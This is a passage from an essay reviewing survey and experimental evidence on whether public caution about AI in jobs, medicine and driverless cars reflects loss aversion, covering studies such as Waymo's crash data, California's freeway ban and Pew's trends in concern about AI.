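| Price falls by 20% instead of staying the same | +0.24 |
| Price falls by 50% instead of staying the same | +0.33 |
| 50 new high-skilled jobs instead of none | +0.08 |
| 150 new high-skilled jobs instead of none | +0.10 |
| 150 low-skilled jobs lost instead of 50 | −0.08 |
| Low-skilled pay falls to $20,000 instead of $25,000 | −0.08 |
| High-skilled pay rises to $150,000 instead of $125,000 | −0.01 (no clear effect) |

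A 20% price cut raised the rating about three times as much as 100 extra job losses lowered it. Magistro and colleagues suggest that prices matter so much because everyone buys things, but only some people work in the threatened occupations. Lower prices may also have been news to people who had mostly heard about job losses.

Even when the company cut 150 of the 200 low-skilled jobs, created no high-skilled jobs and didn't lower prices, the average fairness rating was 3.09, just above neutral. Thinking a decision is fair is not the same as approving of it, because someone can think a company is entitled to automate and still wish it wouldn't. But the researchers also asked people whether they would make the same decision as the company's chief executive, and the same features affected those answers in the same directions.

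### Equal losses and gains

In the table's one comparison between equal numbers of jobs, raising the number of new jobs from 50 to 150 increased the fairness rating by 0.02 points, while the same rise in lost jobs reduced it by 0.08. The loss therefore had about four times the effect of the gain. A rough calculation from the standard errors suggests that chance is unlikely to explain all of the difference between the two effects, but could explain all of the 0.02-point increase. The true ratio might be much higher than 4 or not far above 1.

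The fair comparison between new and lost jobs uses the same step for both, from 50 to 150, because sensitivity diminishes and the first 50 jobs matter more than the next 100. Comparing rows with different steps gives the opposite impression. The first 50 new jobs raised the rating by as much as 100 extra losses lowered it, which makes each new job appear to count twice as much as each lost one. The step from 0 to 50 would be more informative, but every scenario destroyed at least 50 low-skilled jobs.

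The new jobs also go to specialists earning $100,000, while the lost jobs belong to factory workers earning $30,000. Someone who weighs gains and losses equally (λ = 1) could still care more about the factory workers, who have less money to live on while out of work.

The results on pay have the same problem. Magistro and colleagues report that people reacted to deeper pay cuts but not to larger pay rises, which they consider consistent with prospect theory. In the US and Canadian version, both steps are a fifth, from $25,000 to $20,000 for the cut and from $125,000 to $150,000 for the rise. But the cut falls on the company's worst-paid workers and the rise goes to its best-paid. Many people would think it unfair to give the specialists another $25,000 while the factory workers take a cut, whether or not they are loss averse. A better test of loss aversion would have the same factory workers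 either gain or lose $5,000.

Much of the asymmetry in jobs may also come from people who did not follow the numbers. After the first table, the researchers asked how much cheaper the product had become and how many people the company employed before and after. Among participants who got both answers right, 100 more new jobs raised the rating by 0.12 points and 100 more job losses lowered it by 0.15, a ratio of about 1.3 and a difference well within sampling error. The depth of the pay cut also had no clear effect in this group. Among those who got both answers wrong, even halving the price made no detectable difference, so people who have not taken in the benefits can appear to give them too little weight.

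Only price changes clearly affected Americans' ratings. Changes in employment and pay had no clear effect, although small effects are harder to detect in a single country's sample. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Americans are cautious about AI because they weigh lost jobs heavily. However, the survey was done before ChatGPT was released, and factory automation may have seemed less threatening to office workers than generative AI does now.

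### Replacement by a person or by a machine

The cause of job losses affects how people react to them, even when the number of jobs lost is the same. McGill University describes a survey experiment in which the political scientist Leonardo Baccini and colleagues asked 3,500 Americans about layoffs of 1,000 people. Participants expected politicians to intervene when the cause was automation or offshoring, but bankruptcy did not prompt the same demand.

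Stronger loss aversion (a larger λ) cannot explain this difference, because it would increase the weight of all three losses equally. Omission bias might explain it, since a company chooses to automate but seldom chooses to go bankrupt. The difference might also be sensible, because a government has a better chance of changing a profitable company's plans than of saving a failed one.

People also seem to resent machines less than foreign workers. In a Spanish experiment by Gallego, Kuo and Manzano (*Automation versus openness*, 2023), participants were more likely to want the government to stop a company from replacing its staff with foreign workers than with robots. But they did not think that workers who had lost their jobs to technology deserved more or less financial help than those who had lost them to offshoring or bad management. Wu (*Misattributed blame?*, 2021) argues that people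 blame immigrants and workers abroad for economic damage that technology has partly caused. Another explanation for the stronger reaction to offshoring, which the marketing professor Stefano Puntoni gives in the business school publication Knowledge at Wharton, is that people feel the company has broken its social contract.

In 2019, Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni reported that people generally preferred a new worker to a robot as the replacement for someone else, but the preference reversed when they imagined losing their own job. Being replaced by a robot threatened their self-worth less, because people don't compare their personal qualities with a robot's as they do with a colleague's. However, they saw the robot as the greater threat to their economic future.

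Anyone who chose the robot for that reason accepted a worse financial outlook to protect their self-respect. Income is therefore only part of what people fear losing at work. The result also makes it harder to use scenarios about other people's jobs, such as the factory experiment, to predict how workers would react to AI in their own.

### News about one's own job

In March and April 2022, Golin and Rauh asked 4,284 Americans aged 24 to 54 how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, within ten years because of automation, robots and AI (*The Impact of Fear of Automation*, 2023). The average answer was 35%. The researchers then told half of them the average risk that people in their occupation had reported in an earlier survey, attributing the figure either to expert economists or to people in similar jobs. The choice of source made little difference.

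A figure of 75% was bad news for someone who had guessed 20%, and a figure of 20% was good news for someone who had guessed 75%. The experiment therefore compares gains and losses in the same thing, a worker's chance of keeping a job, and groups them by size. The group with the largest surprises covers differences of at least 50 percentage points in either direction.

Very bad news raised support for redistribution, such as higher taxes and a basic income, by 0.34 standard deviations, while good news had no systematic effect. Workers who received very bad news also rated themselves 9.3 percentage points more likely to join or stay in a union, and good news made no difference. But the effects were nearly symmetrical for government spending on retraining and income support for the poor. Very bad news raised support for this spending by 0.29 standard deviations and very good news lowered it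 by 0.25, a ratio of about 1.2.

Even the lopsided results may reflect people's beliefs about the risk more than how they weighed it. A worker who puts the risk to her job at 75% may know that her employer is already testing a replacement, so an average for her occupation would give her little reason to worry less. A worker who says 20% may never have thought about it and could learn more from such an average. Golin and Rauh's comparison would be a better test of loss aversion if it were limited to people who had revised their estimates by equal amounts.

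News of a high risk can also make people want to adapt. Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023) found that workers on average underestimated how easily machines could do their jobs. Learning the true figure made them more worried about their future and more willing to train. Willingness to train rose by five percentage points in the most automatable occupations. In Golin and Rauh's experiment, by contrast, the news did not change workers' intentions to retrain or switch occupation. Neither experiment found that the warnings simply made workers want things to stay as they were.

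Managers seemed to react more strongly to the prospect of lost jobs than to productivity gains. For *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) showed about 2,000 managers in the United States and the UK a two-minute video. Compared with a neutral video, one about AI displacing workers reduced managers' plans to adopt or promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, and their plans to hire or keep staff by 0.2 standard deviations. A video about productivity had no clear average effect.

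The managers became less keen on both hiring people and using AI, so they had not concluded that they should replace people with AI. The researchers suggest that the managers wanted to keep things as they were. The reductions were larger among managers who had been planning to hire, which fits that explanation, but uncertainty about the future is also a good reason to postpone an investment.

The managers' lack of response to the productivity video has a simpler explanation than loss aversion. More than 70% of them already felt positive about AI, and about three-quarters said their teams used it at least weekly, so they learned little from the video. Managers whose teams used AI less did become more willing to promote it after watching. As with the politicians' speeches, nobody had matched the good and bad news for size.

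The experiments on work give very different ratios of losses to gains. The ratio is about 4 for jobs in the full factory sample, 1.3 among people who understood the tables, and 1.2 for attitudes to retraining and income support. For redistribution, good news had too little effect for a ratio to be meaningful. Bad news may have a modestly larger effect than good news in all these results, but a single coefficient would not normally vary so much with the question and the audience. The lowest ratios come from comparisons in which people were paying attention or the good news had a measurable effect, and they are close to the lower estimates of λ from studies of money.

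### What people would pay for a safer occupation

Fear of losing income could produce much of this caution without any loss aversion. People who expect to need help have a reason to want generous government support. Among the workers in Golin and Rauh's study who received no information, those who saw no risk to their jobs wanted an average income tax rate below 15%, while those certain of losing their jobs wanted a rate of about a third.

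By the same reasoning, people exposed to AI do not become defensive if they expect it to raise their income. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that workers in Western Europe whose occupations are highly exposed to AI tend to expect better pay and prospects, and to support redistribution less.

The best evidence on how much people would give up for job security comes from Switzerland. In *How Scary Is the Risk of Automation?*, Cattaneo, Gschwendt and Wolter (2024) asked 5,952 residents aged 25 to 60 to choose careers for an imaginary 40-year-old son or daughter. Each person saw seven pairs of careers that differed in salary, education, seniority and the risk (30%, 45% or 60%) that technology would completely replace the occupation within ten years. One pair included a career paying 115,000 francs with a 45% risk and another paying 130,000 francs with a 60% risk.

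The researchers estimated from these choices that people would give up about 15,300 to 16,400 francs a year, depending on the statistical model, to lower the risk by ten percentage points. That is between 17% and 19% of the median Swiss salary. They would give up less than 1,500 francs for the child to be in top management.

People were willing to give up more than a simple forecast of lost earnings would justify. Suppose the child earns 100,000 francs a year and has 25 years left to work, and that if technology replaces the occupation, it does so after five years and halves the child's pay for the other 20. Ignoring interest, a ten-point increase in risk costs an average of 10% × 50,000 × 20 = 100,000 francs, or 4,000 a year over the 25 years. People were willing to give up nearly four times that. Even if the child earned nothing after the occupation was replaced, the average cost would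 be only 8,000 a year.

Loss aversion of the usual strength does not close the gap. If losses weigh twice as much as gains (λ = 2), the halved pay would count as 8,000 francs a year, still about half of what people would give up. If they also experience the lower salary as a loss, λ multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so the figure returns to 4,000 francs.

Some of the remainder is probably ordinary risk aversion, since a family that loses half its income has to give up things it needs more than the luxuries a higher salary could buy. Some may be the unpriced value of an occupation. People may also have exaggerated how much they would give up because the money was imaginary. Cattaneo and colleagues reply that choices in similar surveys have matched real decisions about jobs quite well, and that people have thought about careers before, unlike the public goods for which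 exaggeration is a known problem. Their respondents also answered as if the risk was real, since those who described themselves as risk-seeking would give up about 1,000 francs less.

One finding does point towards loss aversion. People would pay about 2,400 francs more to protect a career that required a university degree than one that required an apprenticeship, although the survey gave no reason to think a graduate would lose more future pay. Cattaneo and colleagues think people were reluctant to see a larger investment in education go to waste. People may also have expected a graduate to have more trouble finding equally good work.

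Attitudes also differed by age. In the American polls, young people were the most pessimistic about AI and jobs, perhaps because they have the most working years to lose. In the Swiss experiment, everyone chose for a 40-year-old son or daughter, so the stakes didn't depend on the respondent's age. There the pattern reversed, and people aged 50 and over would give up about 2,100 francs more than those under 35. This would make sense if older people are more loss averse, as Mrkva and colleagues found. Cattaneo and colleagues suggest instead that older people have lived through earlier upheavals at work and know what such changes can do.

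The experiment could not settle this, because the imaginary child had no existing career to lose. The statistical model also assumes that people would want the same amount to accept ten more points of risk as they would pay to avoid them. Researchers could check that assumption by telling people which career the child already has, then asking one group how much salary the child should give up for a safer occupation and another how much extra salary would justify a riskier one. If people are loss-averse, the second group should name a much larger amount, as the students with mugs did, but if they only fear for the child's income, the two groups should name similar amounts.

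## Whether AI doctors and drivers are held to a higher standard than people

In studies of work, researchers have to compare unlike things, such as a factory job and a lower price. Medicine and driving allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can count the mistakes that a person and a machine make on the same task. If people are biased towards the status quo, they should demand that AI make far fewer mistakes than the doctor or driver it replaces. They might also demand this because they dislike machines or doubt the figures companies give them.

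### Replacing a doctor and assisting one

In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found across a series of experiments that people were less willing to use a health service provided by an AI than one provided by a comparable human. In one experiment, the researchers described a human and an AI as equally accurate, and participants would pay more to switch from the AI to the human than from the human to the AI. Attachment to the provider they started with would have made them reluctant to switch in either direction, so it can't explain the difference. They seem to have preferred human providers, although that preference could come from being used to human doctors.

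Longoni and colleagues trace the resistance to "uniqueness neglect", a worry that an AI will overlook what is particular about a patient. Resistance was stronger in people who saw themselves as more unusual. It disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the patient was someone else, and when the AI only supported a human's decision. A general dislike of change would probably not disappear in these cases.

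Accuracy could also outweigh the preference for a human. In three of the experiments, participants rated their preference between two providers on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant indifference. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, pointed out that whenever the AI had the better record, the average rating favoured it, ranging from 4.64 to 5.97. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, replied that they had never claimed people always refuse AI. They had found that people preferred a better AI to a worse human less strongly than they preferred a better human to a worse one. In a conjoint experiment that varied the provider, accuracy and price together, the provider mattered slightly more than accuracy and much more than price, though accuracy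 ranged only from 81% to 87%.

Later experiments confirm the resistance to AI replacing people but give mixed results on AI assisting them. Jiang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *More AI, Less Care-Seeking?*, asked 2,790 people in China to imagine taking a persistent headache to an experienced family doctor. Willingness to continue with the doctor averaged 5.94 on a seven-point scale when the doctor used no AI. After adjusting for differences between participants, it was about 0.7 points lower when AI only organised the patient's records, 1.1 lower when AI suggested a diagnosis for the doctor to check, and 1.3 lower when the doctor followed the AI's plan completely. More than half of the largest drop was therefore already present when AI only organised records and the doctor made every medical decision. The scenarios gave no error rates, so some people may have taken any reliance on AI as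 a sign of a weaker doctor.

*Psychological Responses to and Acceptance of Medical AI* (Han, 2026) used a skin-cancer scenario modelled on the 2019 experiments and found that people were less willing to use an AI than a human. Their willingness to use the two together did not differ clearly from their willingness to use either alone, but they trusted the combination less than the human alone. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports a similar result from 2,280 people who read identical medical advice. They rated it less reliable and less empathetic when it was labelled as coming from an AI, or from a doctor working with an AI, than when it was labelled as coming from a doctor alone.

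Patients care less about whether a person or an AI reads a scan when they have to trade that against other things. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, a conjoint study of people with this eye condition, found that the error rate and the presence of a second reader mattered far more than whether the reader was human. Whether the second reader was a person or an AI made almost no difference. Yet several participants commented that AI should not be used at all. A survey that asked only for their opinion of AI might have recorded much more resistance than their choices showed.

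In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, 62.8% of 524 US adults most trusted a doctor who diagnosed a complex case without AI. Another 26.7% preferred a doctor who made a diagnosis and then asked an AI for a second opinion, and 7.8% preferred an AI diagnosis that a doctor checked.

Doubts about accuracy cannot explain all of this. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, 36% of the radiology patients surveyed expected AI to make fewer errors than doctors, and 29% expected it to make more. Although 64% wanted healthcare to use AI, 50% said you could not trust a computer to make a medical decision (23% disagreed). These answers are consistent if people want the machine's accuracy but also want a human to make the decision.

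Some doctors are just as demanding. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* surveyed Australian dermatologists on how accurate an AI must be before doctors use it to support a diagnosis. Of those surveyed, 30.3% said its error rate must match that of the best-performing dermatologist, a standard that by definition most of their colleagues do not meet.

### How safe an automated car has to be

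Researchers have tried to measure how much safer than human drivers people want automated cars to be. *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018) describes an early attempt, in which researchers used people's stated preferences to estimate how much risk they would accept. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked Americans about rides from a company such as Uber. Only 11% said they would ride in an automated car that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver.

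In another of their studies, with 1,925 online participants, people on average wanted an automated car to be safer than 79% of drivers, and a human driver from the same service to be safer than 68%. A typical driver is safer than 50%, so people wanted both to be well above typical, the car by 29 percentage points and the human by 18.

People who rate their own driving more highly demand more of automated cars, but overconfidence does not seem to explain why people demand more of machines than of human drivers. Someone who really is far safer than average would be worse off in a car that is only slightly safer than average. But half of the 1,745 people in the first survey thought that at least 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, which is hard to believe. To test whether such beliefs make people demand more, Shariff and colleagues explained to half of the online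 participants that most people overrate themselves. These participants then placed themselves above 61% of drivers, compared with 73% in the other group. They asked less of human drivers, but not significantly less of automated cars.

Omission bias may explain more. A regulator who approves automated cars has a part in every death they cause, whereas human drivers kill people without anyone having to approve it. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment by Koehler and Gershoff that posed a similar choice. Participants chose a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working over one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. Out of 10,000 people, the first would leave 200 unprotected, while the second would leave 100 unprotected and harm one. Taking either vaccine is an action, so this isn't a pure case of omission bias. Shariff and colleagues call it betrayal aversion,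 an especially strong dislike of harm from something meant to protect. A car that its makers advertise as safer than a human driver could provoke the same reaction.

Unfamiliar failures also worry people. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a survey of 1,112 US adults in May, 59% named technical malfunctions as a disadvantage of driverless taxis and 53% named difficulty with unexpected situations. Only 25% named a lower risk of human error as an advantage. Asked whether they would want to ride in a driverless car, 55% said they probably or definitely would not, 32% said they would, and 4% said they already had.

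The same poll suggests a simpler reason for their reluctance:

| Which is safer now? | The human-driven car | The driverless car | No difference or not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| To ride in, with an average person driving | 65% | 7% | 27% |
| To ride in, with you driving | 72% | 8% | 21% |
| To meet at a crossing, with an average person driving | 61% | 11% | 27% |

Someone who refuses to ride in a driverless car because they think it is more dangerous than an average driver is holding both to the same standard. They may be wrong about the facts, but their refusal isn't evidence of status quo bias. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) found that more than nine in ten had never ridden in one, so most people also have to judge without firsthand experience. The experiments by Shariff and colleagues are more useful here because they specify how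 safe each driver is.

Worry about bad human driving does little to make people favour AI. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (Rafe and Das, 2026) analysed a nationally representative Pew survey. People who were more concerned about speeding, drunk driving and distraction in their area rated AI drivers slightly higher relative to human drivers. But they were also less enthusiastic about AI in general, perhaps because some people see danger everywhere. Their lower enthusiasm reduced their rating of AI drivers, and the two effects almost cancelled out.

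### What people do after a machine makes a mistake

Algorithm aversion is a tendency to prefer human judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm performs better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it in 2015, after finding that people used a superior algorithm less once they had seen it make errors, and forgave its errors less readily than a human's. The same researchers later found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a review, suggests one reason why errors reduce trust so much: patients in two of the studies it covers thought that people learn from their mistakes and AI systems do not.

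Developers can correct an AI system after a failure, so the belief that such systems cannot improve is often wrong. But a machine's error can justifiably count for more than a person's. A fleet of cars may run the same software, so a fault in one could exist in all of them, whereas one driver's lapse is weak evidence about other drivers.

*Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?* (Bizer, Filiz and colleagues, 2024) reports a German experiment on how algorithm aversion interacts with loss aversion. In the experiment, 200 students did a tedious coding task to earn money, then chose between an investment algorithm and a human expert. Half the students had €5 and could lose €3. The rest had €2 and could win another €3. The algorithm had the better odds in both groups.

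| | With the algorithm | With the human expert | Chose the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of loss | 30% chance of losing €3 | 40% chance of losing €3 | 23% |
| Chance of gain | 70% chance of winning €3 | 60% chance of winning €3 | 9% |

Every student would end up with either €2 or €5. Choosing the algorithm raised the average payment from €3.80 to €4.10 in both groups.

Loss aversion alone predicts that the threat of loss will make the algorithm more attractive. The algorithm improves the odds by ten percentage points, which is worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.30 if the €3 is a gain, and 0.1 × 3 × 2 = 0.60 if it is a loss and losses weigh twice as much (λ = 2). Bizer and colleagues expected this pattern but found the opposite. They think the threat made the decision feel more serious, and in other experiments, algorithm aversion increased with the seriousness of the consequences.

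The 14-point difference has a margin of error of about 10 points, and losing €3 is much less serious than a missed cancer. Even so, the result shows that stronger resistance under the threat of loss does not always indicate a higher λ, because the students who chose the expert accepted a greater chance of losing money. Of all the students, 84% chose the algorithm when they could see that its odds were better.

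### Waymo's record and California's freeway ban

Crash data from robotaxis can now be compared with the level of safety people say they require. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. Its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury, regardless of fault, than human drivers would have been over the same distance. That is 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 for Waymo and 1,026 for human drivers. There were 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, or roughly 3 compared with 58. Both reductions exceed the 75% in the 2018 study, although that study concerned deaths.

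This analysis is Waymo's own. According to Quartz (2026), outside researchers have reviewed the work behind such figures, some of which Waymo did with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Analysts still point out that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

A separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, covered about 50 million driverless miles and also found an advantage for Waymo, but a smaller one. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile. The study covered 2021 to 2024 and included crashes without injuries, so the two percentages do not conflict. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers, but the institute counted only 64 police-reportable driverless crashes across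 all four cities, so the Austin figure could be partly chance.

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department cited repeated entries into active construction zones despite corrective measures, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three cars drove into a closure on Highway 101 on November 5. Another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions at the Highway 101 site. It then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. The ban was the second halt to Waymo's Californian freeway service in 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California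 Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

The ban looks like a double standard, because human drivers enter construction zones too and no state responds by banning all of them from freeways. But the Waymo errors were connected, since three cars made the same mistake at the same place after the company had tried to fix the problem. The next closure might also have had workers in it. Waymo's safety figures do not show that the ban was a mistake, because Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets.

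The department imposed the ban in response to a specific hazard and did not have to show that human drivers would injure fewer of the same passengers. The ban therefore does not establish that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers on freeways. If those passengers now travel with human drivers who crash more often, the ban could cause more injuries than it prevents. Finding out would require comparing freeway crashes per mile for Waymo's cars and human drivers.

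### What a higher standard costs

Suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths a year in a region, and replacing them with automated cars would reduce that to 60. A regulator who requires an 80% reduction before release must wait until the cars would cause only 20. Each year of waiting means 40 extra deaths.

Shariff and colleagues recount a similar calculation for the United States by the research organisation RAND. RAND found that releasing automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they were nearly perfect. Earlier release would also produce data for improving the cars. The same reasoning, with much larger numbers, appears in arguments against delaying superintelligence. But Shariff and colleagues warn that early crashes could turn the public against automated cars and delay their adoption for longer.

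Loss aversion of the usual strength would not lead anyone to require an 80% reduction in deaths. If the 60 people whom automated cars kill are all different from the 100 whom human drivers would have killed, someone could count 100 lives gained and 60 lost. If they weigh losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2), the total is 100 − 120 = −20, and they would reject the cars. But they would accept them once deaths fell by more than half, to below 50. They would need a λ of 5 to insist on no more than 20 deaths. The 75% requirement in the 2018 study implies a λ of 4, about twice the highest average in studies of money.

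Distrust can lead people to set a high safety threshold even if they have no bias. Someone who thinks companies exaggerate safety gains by a factor of two would need to hear a claim of 80% to believe in a 40% reduction. They would accept a smaller claimed reduction if someone they trusted had measured it.

One reason to demand more than a better average is that an average can hide who is harmed. Suppose 20 of the 100 people killed by human drivers are pedestrians, compared with 30 of the 60 killed by automated cars. Total deaths fall by 40, but pedestrian deaths rise by 10, and pedestrians get none of the convenience of the ride. A careful driver with half the average risk would also be worse off in an automated car, where the risk is 60% of that average. This objection has less force against Waymo, whose cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, according to Quartz. It may have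 more force in medicine, where an AI that is accurate on average could still do badly with patients unlike those in its training data. Of the Australian dermatologists, 82% wanted to know which populations that data covered.

The example also assumes that everyone knows the cars would cause 60 deaths, which would be hard to prove. Shariff and colleagues cite a RAND estimate that demonstrating a safety advantage could take billions of miles of driving, and that smaller advantages take more. A large margin is easier to verify, which is a good reason to set a high bar while data are scarce and lower it later. But the data can come only from cars on the road. Many people would accept a compromise. *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (Wilson, 2026) describes a November 2026 poll in which Toronto residents were willing to let Waymo test its cars as long as a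 human driver stayed behind the wheel.

Accountability may matter to people regardless of the crash rate. Among the radiology patients, 71% wanted the doctor to be responsible for decisions that involved AI, and 40% of the Americans in YouGov's poll named confusion over liability as a disadvantage of driverless taxis. In a survey by the University of Texas at Austin, three in four Americans said communities should have a say in how transport uses AI, and the same share wanted to be able to take manual control of an automated car if something went wrong. A stricter safety threshold provides none of these things, since a car that is 80% safer can still kill someone and leave the family with nobody to hold responsible. A law making the operator liable for crashes would address that complaint without the regulator having to keep the cars off the road in the meantime.

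## Whether caution fades as AI becomes familiar

People who dislike a change only because it is a change should mind it less once they are used to it. In Alesina and Passarelli's model, this is how a majority comes to defend a policy it used to oppose. If caution about AI is status quo bias, the spread of chatbots should have weakened people's objections, and giving up AI should have begun to feel like a loss. So far, some people treat giving up AI as a loss, but the public's objections have not weakened.

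### Concern and use since 2021

Use of generative AI has grown quickly. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 45% of US adults used it in August 2024 and 56% in November 2025. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44% of adults used ChatGPT in February 2026, up from 34% a year earlier, although Pew changed the question's wording between the two surveys.

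Pew has also asked Americans every year since 2021 how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the share who were more concerned than excited:

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
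| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Almost all of the overall rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became widely known. Concern then stayed level for three years while use kept growing. It fell, as the bias view predicts, only among people aged 50 to 64, from 59% to 47%. But this group is unlikely to be the most familiar with AI, since 28% of adults aged 50 and over use ChatGPT, compared with 57% of younger adults. Among the under-30s, concern rose by 16 points in two years.

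People over 65 were the least pessimistic about AI's effects in the Annenberg surveys but the most concerned in every year of the Pew data. The Pew result fits Mrkva and colleagues' finding that older people are more loss averse. However, the gap in concern between the oldest and youngest adults shrank from 20 points in 2024 to 4 in 2026. Young people are unlikely to have become much more loss averse in two years. A change in what they expect from AI is a more plausible cause, as the share of under-30s who think AI will reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% over the same period.

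Another survey seemed to show people getting used to AI until 2026, when concern rose again. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a report on its annual survey with Bentley University, the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, it reached 47%, up from 27% in 2024. Meanwhile, the share of all adults who called themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% to 70%.

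The Swiss became less accepting of AI after ChatGPT appeared. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) asked 1,514 people in early 2022 and another 1,488 in summer 2023 whether AI should make seven kinds of decision, including granting loans, diagnosing patients and releasing prisoners. Averaged over the seven, the share who found this "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%, and the share who wanted only humans to decide rose from 18% to 26%. By the second survey, 45% had tried ChatGPT. Acceptance held fairly steady among people with university degrees and fell among those with less education.

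A defender of the bias view could reply that Pew asks about the *increased* use of AI, so people are judging a further change from whatever they are used to when asked. Someone comfortable with existing chatbots could still worry about what comes next. If AI advances as fast as people adapt, concern will stay level, as it did from 2023 to 2026. This is possible, but it makes the bias view much harder to test, because concern could last for decades without counting against it.

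The Swiss survey avoids this problem because its list of decisions stayed the same. But although people had become familiar with chatting with an AI by 2023, few in Switzerland had experience of an AI deciding who leaves prison, so little had happened to shift their reference point for such decisions. The Swiss results are consistent with the bias view if people have to get used to each use of AI separately.

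### Working for an algorithm

A field experiment that began in February 2023 tested whether experiencing one kind of AI decision changes people's opinions about other kinds. The researchers recruited American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and 1,502 completed the final survey. The workers first said whether they supported using algorithms instead of human officials for decisions such as granting parole, allocating food stamps and choosing where police patrol.

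Three days later, the researchers invited the workers back for a paid job. Some workers read that an algorithm had assessed them and assigned their task, while others read that a member of staff had done so. About half got the task they wanted, which paid $3, and the rest got one that paid $1. In reality the researchers had assigned the tasks at random, and both involved the same work.

Several days after the job, what looked like a different employer asked the workers about public policy again. The researchers found no evidence that having an algorithm as a boss had changed workers' support for algorithms in government, whether it had given them the better or the worse task. The workers had noticed the algorithm, however, since those who got their task from it were less satisfied with the task and put less effort into it than those who got theirs from a person.

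The workers' opinions did change with what they read during the job. Each worker rated the tone of eight expert comments, which were mostly positive about AI, mostly negative about AI, or about fashion. One policy they were asked about would let an algorithm decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction. Compared with the fashion comments, the positive comments raised support for this policy by 12 percentage points, and the negative ones lowered it by 8. Workers who were sceptical at first also became more supportive after reading the positive comments. The average change across all the policies was small, and opinions on parole hardly changed. Overall, the positive comments seem to have had more effect than the negative ones, the reverse of what Palm and colleagues found with their articles.

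One short job is a weak test of whether people get used to AI, since a reference point might take months to move. The workers also had no reason to grow attached to the algorithm, because it made a decision about them and gave them nothing to keep using. Studying daily chatbot users would be a better test of attachment.

### What people want in return for giving up AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, for one month in exchange for money. Each person received a single hypothetical offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers used the share who accepted at each amount to estimate how much users would need:

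| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median | $3.39 | $11.48 |

The averages are high because a minority of users are very attached to AI. In March 2026, half of users would have gone without it for a month for $11.48 or less, but 12% turned down even $500. The median regular user wanted about $37 more than the median infrequent user.

These amounts show that many users would count losing AI as a loss, but not that they are loss averse. The median rose about 22-fold in fifteen months, from $0.52 in a December 2024 survey of 502 people. If people had started to see giving up AI as a loss, a λ of 2 would account for a doubling. The remaining 11-fold rise would have to come from something else, such as better models, people finding more uses for them, or chance, since the early figure is close to zero and the sample was small. In an update, *What is generative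 AI worth?* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the value per user fell slightly between March and July 2026, although growth in the number of users raised the total.

A test of loss aversion would compare how much money people would want to give up AI with how much they would pay to get it. No study seems to have measured both for the same AI service. The nearest evidence on payment is in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025), which used choices involving real money to measure the most parents would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their teenager. The results imply that when parents imagined 20% of other teenagers using AI, they would pay at most about $18 on average, or $6 a month.

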